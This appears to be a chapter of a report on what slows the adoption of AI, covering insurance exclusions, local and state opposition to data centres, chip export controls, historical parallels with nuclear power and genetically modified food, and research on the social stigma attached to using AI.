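A firm can normally insure itself against expensive mistakes, so the price and availability of insurance affect whether it adopts AI. Many older policies don't mention AI, which leaves insurers with risks they never priced. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

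Insurers have little past data on AI's mistakes, and they fear that the same mistake will hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 140. If all the firms use the same model and a single fault affects them all, the average is still 100 claims a year. But the insurer then has no claims in most years and, about once a century, 10,000 claims worth $10 billion, which few insurers could survive.

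No study appears to have measured whether the exclusions have slowed the use of AI. The Census figures given earlier show that the share of American firms using it kept rising after January 2026, so any effect on the total must be small compared with whatever is driving adoption. Many firms may not have noticed a change in their policies, and the most common uses, such as drafting marketing copy, rarely lead to large claims.

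Exclusions could matter much more where a firm can't work without insurance. For instance, a hospital may require its suppliers to carry liability cover, and a supplier whose policy excludes AI might lose the contract. Some insurers now sell separate AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and newer firms such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company test an AI agent against safety standards before they insure it. A supplier whose agent fails has to improve it or find a customer willing to take the risk.

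## Data centres, electricity and chips

Even if a firm can afford AI and insure against its mistakes, it can't use AI unless somebody has the chips and electricity to run it. Most AI runs in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. Voters, utilities and governments can limit where companies build data centres, how much power the centres get and which chips they contain.

### From chips to answers

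A few factories, mainly in Taiwan, make virtually all advanced AI chips. These factories depend on equally few suppliers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A developer or cloud company installs the chips in a data centre, which draws electricity from the grid or from its own generators. When somebody asks a chatbot a question, it travels by optical fibre to a data centre, where a group of chips computes the answer and sends it back.

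AI data centres mainly train models and run them for users. Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running one copy of it takes far fewer chips, but a popular chatbot needs many copies running day and night.

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so a 50-megawatt data centre can run about 35,000 H100s. Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. At that rate, 50 megawatts could power 5 billion requests a day, about twice as many as ChatGPT received in mid-2025. An AI agent that works on a program for hours can use thousands of times as much energy as one short answer. A shortage of computing power would therefore limit heavy use much more than casual questions, and most further spread among firms depends on heavy use.

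### How a shortage slows use

A developer that runs short of chips can raise its prices, limit how much each customer uses or delay a launch. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it first offered the model only to subscribers paying $200 a month, because it had run out of chips. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers. A shortage of chips was also the reason it included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, as described earlier.

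Space for new chips is scarce too. In the main American markets, the share of data-centre capacity that was vacant fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026 despite record construction, according to figures from the property company CBRE (Vincent, 2026). The research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 might arrive late. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* attributes the possible delays to scarce power, slow permits and local opposition.

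Efficiency gains make up for much of the delay when chips arrive late. Suppose a developer plans to double its chips in a year, but half of the new ones arrive late, leaving it with 1.5 times as many as before. If each chip can also produce three times as many answers, the developer can serve 4.5 times as many as before instead of six times. If it keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, it makes up the difference in a little over two months. Real gains can be larger. Google said the energy used by a typical Gemini request had fallen 33-fold in a year. Cheaper answers also encourage people to ask for more, so chips can stay scarce even while use grows quickly.

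Companies can also build elsewhere. Vincent reports that Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia, long the centre of the industry, in data-centre construction. Users barely notice the move, because a signal crosses the United States in a few hundredths of a second. If one county refuses data centres, it therefore does little to slow the use of AI, even within the county. Refusals have more effect when many places with good power supplies refuse at once. A chip shortage is harder to escape, because companies can't solve it by moving.

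### Who can refuse a data centre

Most refusals come from city councils and county boards, which control zoning. They can reject one project, rezone land to bar new data centres, or stop accepting applications while they write new rules. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). In September the board of Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline in the trade publication DCD. Loudoun has more data centres than almost anywhere else in the world, but the pause doesn't close any of them.

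States have been more cautious. Legislators in 14 states have proposed restrictions (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium in the spring, but the governor vetoed it.

New York was the first state to pause permits for large data centres. In June, its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits (Dalban, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Instead of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order on 14 July. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts until officials finish a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (law firm Foley, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

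The order leaves several ways to keep building. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists exemptions for data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Projects whose applications were already complete can go ahead, and so can a 49-megawatt data centre, which has room for about 34,000 H100s. But the pause could affect a lot of planned capacity. In May, large projects asking to join New York's grid had requested nearly 12 gigawatts, more than 8 of which had entered the queue in 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that campaigners were pressing Hochul in early December to sign a stricter bill.

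Legislators can also stop subsidising data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11% of recent American bills on data centres would have created or increased incentives for them, down from 32% in Bernard's review a year earlier. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group. Most bills never become law, so these figures are better evidence of a change in politicians' attitudes than of a change in what developers pay.

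Utility rules can have a large effect on plans for new data centres. In 2023 the utility AEP Ohio stopped agreeing to connect new data centres in central Ohio. Two years later the state's regulator let it resume on condition that large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the missing projects had probably been speculative, since developers often ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. The rule therefore shortened the queue more than it reduced the amount of AI people will eventually use, and it may have helped serious projects connect sooner.

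In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Several leading House Democrats urged a national moratorium after the November elections, according to the Alabama Reflector. A national moratorium would remove the easiest way for companies to avoid state restrictions, which is to build in another state. Companies could still put newer chips in existing buildings or build abroad, and President Trump would almost certainly veto a moratorium bill. He has said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (quoted in Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*).

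### How many projects opposition has stopped

Three organisations count the data centre projects that opponents have stopped, and their totals differ. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) found that developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of American projects by early October after sustained local opposition. Heatmap surveys officials and searches regulatory filings and local news.

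The climate company Relae published a much lower count in November. It found that opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion between July and September, up from seven projects a year earlier. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), local governments rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes delays. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter.

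| Source | Months of 2026 | What it counted | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 projects blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September | 16 projects stopped | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | July to September | Projects cancelled | About $130 billion |

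Heatmap's figure for the summer is twice Relae's, although both count cancellations. Heatmap thinks its own total is too low because developers disclose the value of only about 60% of projects. But announced values can be inflated, since a developer may announce a huge campus before it has customers or power. None of the counts can show what would have happened without the opposition. If a developer that has failed to find electricity withdraws during a local dispute, the cancellation looks like a victory for the protesters.

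The consultancy Exponent (2025) found that an early Data Center Watch report, which analysts had compiled with help from language models, listed several large projects as blocked even though no local group had opposed them. In each case, the developer had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. Data Center Watch belongs to a company that sells intelligence on AI, and it charges for the project-level data that outsiders would need to check its totals.

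Opposition is clearly growing, whichever count is best. Data Center Watch had identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states by September, according to TechSpot. But Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* lists roughly $3 trillion of American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030, and $260 billion is only about 9% of that. The percentage is rough because the two lists don't cover exactly the same projects. Some of the cancelled projects will also reappear elsewhere.

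### What happened in Texas

Complaints about data centres led Texas to briefly halt approvals statewide. By late 2025, large customers, mostly data centres, had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts to the state's main grid, over twice as much as Texans had ever used at once. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until the state had audited every data centre seeking a connection, because he feared that rising demand would make the power supply unreliable (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Opposition to the projects was also growing, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*.

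The audit was a smaller change than it sounded. The grid operator, ERCOT, had already planned to audit several of the projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements. ERCOT aimed to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The order didn't cover many other projects (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

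On 18 November, about 15 weeks after the order, the state's environmental regulators resumed reviewing permits, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Projects with an environmental permit still need a grid connection. If a data centre takes two years to build, a 15-week delay adds about 14% to that time, and less if the developer orders equipment and prepares the site in the meantime. The audit could speed up the remaining projects if it removes speculative ones from the queue.

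The federal government, by contrast, has been trying to get data centres built faster. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews of large data centres and to offer federal land for them. In October the energy secretary asked the commission that regulates interstate electricity to take charge of connecting customers that need more than 20 megawatts to the grid, which states and utilities had mostly handled. The Energy Department has also ordered ageing coal plants to stay open.

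These measures don't override local zoning on private land, so a county can still refuse a project. Texas also keeps its main grid largely outside the commission's authority. Federal help matters most for projects that already have local support but lack power or a permit.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them. The Trump administration then loosened them. A January 2026 rule lets the Commerce Department decide case by case whether to approve sales to China of chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200, and limits the number sold. The rule kept Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips off limits. The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying some of the American chips on offer because it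 wants them to use Chinese ones.

The Biden administration had planned a much wider system in January 2025. Its rule on "AI diffusion" sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies would have been able to buy chips with few restrictions. About two dozen countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, would have been unable to buy any. Most other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland, would have been limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over about three years, though approved companies could have installed more. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

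Despite its name, the rule would have done little to stop ordinary people in those countries from using AI. People in Brazil, for example, can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. By the figures above, 50,000 H100s could also answer about 7 billion short requests a day. The rule would have done more to stop these countries from training leading models or running many agents at home. Export orders that cover access to models, such as the one against Anthropic in June, affect users much more directly.

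The export controls on China have contributed to a large gap in hardware. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites, so it doesn't show China's share of the world's computing power. It also can't show how much of the gap the controls caused, because China already trailed in chipmaking before they began.

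Smuggling weakens the controls. Grunewald and Fist, of the think tank CNAS, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

The controls have held back Chinese models less than a 14-fold gap between data centres might suggest, since the best open-weight ones trail by only months. Chinese developers need American chips most for training. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Huawei's chips and returned to Nvidia's, while still using Huawei's to serve users. Training a model ends, but serving it takes more chips as the number of users grows. Chip controls therefore probably slow the heavy use of AI inside China, and of Chinese chatbots abroad, more than they slow the development of Chinese models. They also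 don't prevent companies such as Airbnb from running Chinese models on American servers.

### Whether governments could lose the option

Chips give governments a hold over AI only while AI needs many of them in places that officials can find. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, published in August, argues that governments could lose this hold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. His argument concerns the power to stop new models, and he would let people keep using existing ones. It runs as follows:

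1. Governments can restrain AI most easily by limiting training, because a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.
2. They can enforce such a limit only if they know where most of the chips are.
3. Chips are spreading to more owners and countries, better methods need fewer chips, and researchers are learning to train one model across many small sites.
4. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove that its developer has deleted every copy.
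5. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so governments should start tracking chips now.

The first premise is sound. Even Kimi K3, which is unusually hard to run, needs about 64 chips. Based on the H100 figure, these would draw roughly 90 kilowatts, which an office building can supply. The fourth premise is also hard to dispute, since the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

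The second and third premises are partly true, and the timing depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take 1,000 in just over four years at the slow rate, or in just over one year at the fast rate. These estimates come from years when researchers could experiment on ever more chips, so progress might slow under a strict limit. It might also speed up if AI takes over the research. Most AI computing power is still in a small number of large data centres, as Barnett acknowledges, which leaves governments time to act.

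A weaker point in Barnett's argument is the definition of a dangerous model, which includes any model that people could modify to give substantial help in building a catastrophic one. Leading developers already use their models to help build the next generation, so the window before dangerous models exist may have closed on a strict reading of the definition, though it could stay open for years on a looser one. Barnett accepts that nobody can yet measure which models meet the definition.

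He also worries that people will become too dependent on AI to accept restraint. The opposition to data centres suggests that wider use can instead make people more willing to accept it. But that opposition could hinder his plan for governments to keep chips in a few large, easily monitored data centres and sell remote access to everyone else. Local bans and size limits give companies reasons to use more, smaller sites, or to build in countries that might refuse inspections.

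### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best-known case of a technology slowed by permits, costs and local opposition. In 1971 a federal court required American regulators to examine each reactor's environmental effects more thoroughly, and safety rules multiplied during the decade. Design changes during construction caused delays, and utilities paid interest on unfinished plants for years. American utilities cancelled nearly half of the about 250 reactors they ordered.

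The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows how much power local officials can have. In the 1960s its owner expected to spend about $75 million on it. By the mid-1980s the owner had spent more than $5 billion and essentially finished the plant. In 1983, four years after the Three Mile Island accident, Suffolk County concluded that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. Federal regulators eventually licensed the reactor anyway, but the owner had already agreed to close it, and it never sold electricity.

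Opposition was only one cause of the slowdown in US reactor construction. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, partly because growth in electricity demand had fallen by more than half. France, meanwhile, built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs and was getting about 70% of its electricity from them by the late 1980s. Local refusal was most effective in the United States because plants there were already becoming bad investments.

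Data centres are harder to slow than nuclear reactors. Demand for AI is rising quickly, a data centre takes perhaps two years to build instead of ten, and its owner can put it almost anywhere with power and a fibre connection. A town that rejects a data centre loses tax revenue, but its residents can still use the same chatbots, whereas rejecting a reactor means giving up its electricity, although the grid can bring power from elsewhere. Anyone with enough chips can also download and run an open-weight model, which has no equivalent for reactors.

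AI may partly reverse even the slowdown in nuclear power. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner plans to reopen it, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from it for 20 years.

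## Custom, stigma and public refusal

People who vote against a data centre can still use a chatbot. Whether they do depends partly on custom, meaning the habits and expectations of the people around them. Most people copy friends and colleagues, worry about how others will judge them, and avoid companies they distrust. Managers, editors, clergy and campaigners can all influence custom, though nobody can change it by order.

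### How small differences in attitude change what people do

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why attitudes can be a poor guide to behaviour. Imagine 100 people who will each adopt something once enough others have. One will adopt before anyone else does, another needs one earlier adopter, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person adopts, which persuades the second, and eventually all 100 do. Now suppose the person who needed one earlier adopter needs two instead. The first person adopts and nobody follows, even though the two groups would look almost the same in a poll.

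This trap mostly doesn't apply to AI because so many people will try a free chatbot in private. Custom matters more for use that others can see. People can copy only what they notice, so if half of all users hide their AI use, the effect is like halving the influence of existing users in the Bass model, which delayed the halfway point by about three years in the earlier example. Fear of being judged can therefore slow the spread of AI even if no user gives it up.

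### What people think of colleagues who use AI

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with more than 4,400 people to test whether this fear is justified. According to Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 497 people in the first experiment imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to say how they had done the work.

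The second experiment found that this worry was justified. Its 1,215 participants read about fictional employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups, regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation.

In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who didn't either, while frequent users were more likely to choose the daily user. The last experiment asked 1,006 people to assess candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital tasks, where AI was plainly useful,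 and AI users seemed slightly more suitable.

All these participants judged strangers from a few lines of text. A manager who has worked with someone for ten years has better evidence of whether that person is lazy, so the penalty may be smaller in a real office.

An experiment at a large Chinese technology company offers an estimate of the stigma among professionals. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Reviewers who believed that the programmer had used AI rated the programmer's competence 9% lower on average, and the reduction was larger for women and older workers. The standardized difference (d), which divides the gap in ratings by their typical spread, was 0.31 overall, but 0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had. A d of 0.46 means that the average programmer believed to have used AI was rated below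 about 68% of those who were not.

Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) gave 491 British people 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the £1 bonus a stranger had earned by counting emojis. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of the bonus. When the stranger had relied on AI for every task, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus on average, spending about 7 pence of their own money. Some people destroy money in such games without any grievance, so AI use doesn't explain all of the destruction, but participants destroyed more as a stranger's use of AI rose. Denying AI use didn't help much, as strangers who only reported using none lost more than those whom the experimenters had observed using none.

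### Whether the fear of judgement reduces use

These experiments measure what observers think and do, while Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured how the workers themselves responded. He hired 450 freelancers to sort images. They gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. All knew that an evaluator would help decide who got further work at double the pay. For some workers, the evaluator saw only how accurate they were, and for others also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

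Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on AI was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to 76.4%. They accepted this loss even though they knew the evaluator was instructed to judge them on expected accuracy. Telling them that the evaluator already knew their good record made no difference.

Almog later had returning workers rate one another and tied each worker's pay to their partner's accuracy. The workers treated three extra accepted recommendations as slightly worse than one wrong answer. They apparently expected evaluators to be as harsh as they were themselves.

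Outside experiments, many workers keep quiet about using AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) quotes one worker on older colleagues who look down on generative AI: "it's just best not to agitate them". Freelancers have a particular reason for secrecy, according to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), because their next job depends on clients' reviews, and clients judge novices more harshly than established professionals for using AI.

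Requiring people to disclose their AI use can reduce it. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* reports that when an engineering executive at Adidas tried mandatory labels, his engineers stopped using AI because they didn't want Claude to share the credit for their best work. That is one manager's account, but it fits Almog's result. An employer or professional body could slow AI use by making it visible, without banning it.

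### Whether the penalty fades as AI becomes common

At the Chinese company, 41% of reviewers had adopted AI. Weighting the penalties that adopters and non-adopters imposed by the size of each group gives an average of 0.28, close to the 0.31 the experiment found. If 98% had adopted AI and nothing else had changed, the average would be about 0.03.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether engineers judge code differently when told that its author used AI. The study asked 447 Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code, to review four short pieces of code with random labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of competence (d = 0.07). The engineers did rate the same code higher when the label named a senior author, so the experiment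 could detect bias. But the AI label was part of a short message beside the code, and some reviewers may have missed it. Most of the researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI programming tools.

Other evidence suggests that wide use of AI isn't enough to remove the stigma. In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trust someone less after that person admits to using AI. The effect was weaker among people who liked technology but remained even among frequent users, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

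Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment from spring 2026 in which 961 American office workers judged the same email. Those who learned that its writer had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for an important project. In a separate Atlassian survey, 94% of American office workers had used AI in the previous month. The stigma of laziness nearly vanished among people whose own teams celebrated AI, though they may have liked AI before joining those teams. Atlassian advises managers to celebrate AI, which suits its business of selling office software.

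The type of work probably explains much of the disagreement. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticise AI use much less for code or schedules than for messages meant to show personal care. In 16 experiments with 27,491 people, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* found that readers consistently rated creative writing lower if they believed AI had written it or helped. A programmer's colleagues mainly want the program to work, but someone who receives a condolence letter wants to know that the sender made an effort.

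The penalty therefore seems to fade where colleagues use AI for the same technical work and a person remains responsible for the result. Programmers are also becoming more open about using AI. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that open-source developers increasingly gave AI explicit credit over three years, though they mentioned AI tools about as often as before. For personal and creative work, there is no sign yet that the penalty will soon disappear.

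### Disliking AI and using it anyway

In a poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

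Opinion elsewhere varies widely. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about AI products, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks was 85% in China, 70% in Malaysia, 44% in Western Europe and 38% in the United States, according to Malay Mail (2026). Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of people in Britain said AI products made them nervous and 29% were excited. Some of the regional difference may come from the samples, because Ipsos mostly surveys people online, and in several poorer countries its respondents are richer, better educated and more urban than the population.

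Dislike has done little to keep people from using AI. If 62% of American adults use generative AI and 64% think AI is developing too fast, at least 26% must be in both groups. The two figures come from different surveys, but a few points of error wouldn't change the conclusion. ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide more than doubled between April 2025 and September 2026. Comparing countries also gives little support to the idea that attitudes determine use, since American firms are nearly twice as likely as formal Indian firms to use AI.

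This behaviour isn't necessarily hypocritical, because the American poll asked about the pace of development, and someone can find a chatbot useful while fearing what later ones will do. A person who gives up AI loses its help without noticeably slowing anyone else, whereas a ban they vote for also binds their competitors. So dislike of AI has had more visible effects on school boards and county councils, which have restricted classroom AI and data centres, than on the number of people who use chatbots.

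Opinion can also soften as people gain experience with AI. Stanford HAI reports that between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. ChatGPT launched and spread during those years, but the surveys can't show that using AI caused the change.

### Boycotts

The largest boycott of an AI product so far, QuitGPT, began in early 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*, the organisers claimed by February that more than 700,000 people had pledged to cancel paid ChatGPT subscriptions, but nobody had verified the number. The boycott grew sharply at the end of that month, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused.

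On 28 February, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at about four times the previous day's rate, according to figures from the research company Sensor Tower reported in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day and another 5% the next. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 37% on 27 February and 51% on 28 February. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) reports that Claude soon passed ChatGPT in Apple's App Store.

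ChatGPT still had about 250 million daily mobile users after the backlash, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. Organisers claimed 2.5 million signatures by March, a figure repeated in The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, but that equals only about 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in September. If 700,000 people had really cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a year, OpenAI would have lost $168 million, a little over 1% of its reported 2025 revenue.

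The boycott moved customers from one developer to another, so it probably did almost nothing to slow the spread of AI. It could still affect developers' conduct, because a company that loses customers over a military contract has a reason to negotiate different terms next time.

Customers can also punish firms that use AI. In April 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and angry users attacked it on social media. Its daily users still grew by about 40% in the year to mid-2025, but this was at the low end of its forecast. Its chief executive attributed the weak result partly to his own remarks about AI. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes research in which labelling advertisements as AI-made cut the share of people who clicked on them by 2.23 percentage points, with a stronger effect for handmade products. Advertisers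 who expect such a loss may use less AI, or stop mentioning it where the law lets them.

### Rules set by publishers, artists and churches

Publishers can do more than an individual reader because they decide what reaches an audience. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions for several weeks in February 2023 after a flood of AI-written stories, and it still refuses them. In January 2026 Bandcamp, a website where musicians sell their work, banned music made wholly or largely by AI.

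Such rules are easier to maintain where audiences want human work and plenty of it is available. The journal *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023 but allowed it with disclosure before the end of the year. Its readers mainly want sound results, and many researchers want help with their English.

The streaming service Deezer took the milder step of labeling music made entirely by AI and leaving it out of recommendations. In November 2025 it was receiving about 50,000 such tracks a day, a third of all new uploads, but they accounted for about 0.5% of listening. Most new songs find few listeners whoever makes them, so the policy doesn't fully explain the low share. Even so, a gatekeeper can limit the audience for AI's output without limiting how much is produced.

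Religious leaders can reach far more people, but they have mostly asked for moral limits on AI rather than abstinence. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. His most direct request about everyday use came in February, when he urged the priests of Rome not to let AI write their homilies.

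Nobody appears to have measured whether the encyclical changed how much Catholics use AI, and the response to an older encyclical is a reason not to assume it did. In 1968 Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Church's ban on artificial contraception, a far stricter instruction than any on AI. Four decades later, the Guttmacher Institute calculated from a government survey that 98% of American Catholic women who had ever had sex had used a method the Church forbids. Any church would find it hard to influence private use at home. Priests are more likely to follow Leo's request to them, because bishops supervise them and a congregation may notice if a homily sounds AI-written.

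### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, have limited their use of technology for more than a century. Each church district, usually 20 to 40 families, has its own unwritten code of conduct, which members discuss and reaffirm twice a year before communion. They ask how a device would affect the community. A car, for example, would let families live far apart and show off their wealth.

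Amish districts often distinguish between using a technology and owning it. Most forbid members to own cars but let them hire drivers. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, churches banned telephones from homes around 1910 and later let neighbours share one in a hut outside, where it wouldn't interrupt meals. Many districts refuse electricity from the public grid but allow batteries, solar panels or tools that run on compressed air. Some Amish businesses pay outsiders to run their websites.

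This works because members want to belong and know what they risk by breaking the rules. They choose baptism as young adults, and if a baptised member persistently breaks the code, relatives and neighbours may shun them by limiting their dealings with them. More than four in five children nevertheless join the church. Neighbours can easily see a car or a power line, but smartphones have been harder to control because a member can carry one in a pocket.

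Other parents have borrowed part of this method without the religion. In the American "Wait Until 8th" campaign, families promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when the child is about 14. The promise takes effect only once ten families in the same grade have signed, so no child is the only one without a smartphone. In a small school, a similar promise could work for chatbots, at least those that children use where their parents can see.

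### How Europe rejected genetically modified food

European shoppers bought genetically modified food before they rejected it. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes. It cost less by weight than ordinary purée and sold well, reaching about 1.8 million tins by 1999.

Trust collapsed after March 1996, when the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, having assured them for years that beef was safe. Modified soya soon arrived from America mixed with the ordinary kind, so shoppers could not choose between them. Environmental groups campaigned against it, newspapers wrote of "Frankenstein food", and in 1998 the supermarket chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own brand. By the end of 1999 its main British competitors had done the same or promised to, and large food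 manufacturers followed.

Governments reinforced the retailers' decision. The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and since 2004 it has required labels on food with more than 0.9% of a modified ingredient. Since 2015, more than half of its member countries have opted out of growing such crops. The refusal continued even after the European Commission concluded in 2010, from more than 130 research projects, that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding.

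Europe's refusal of genetically modified food has a large gap, which is animal feed. Europe imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year to feed animals, most of it modified, and shops don't have to label meat, milk and eggs as coming from animals that ate it. Shoppers continued to refuse modified products that they could recognise and replace cheaply. Farmers kept using modified soya because other feed would have cost them more.

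### Whether AI meets the same conditions

| What made refusal last | Amish districts | Modified food in Europe | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people can decide for many | Members of a small church | Supermarket chains | Developers and app stores, which earn money from AI |
| Others can detect a breach | Neighbours see a car or power line | Laboratories can test food | Users can hide it, and detection software makes mistakes |
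| Refusing costs little | Members can hire a driver or share a telephone | Other food cost about the same | Users lose time and sometimes income |
| Breaking the rule is expensive | Shunning | Lost customers | Some colleagues disapprove |

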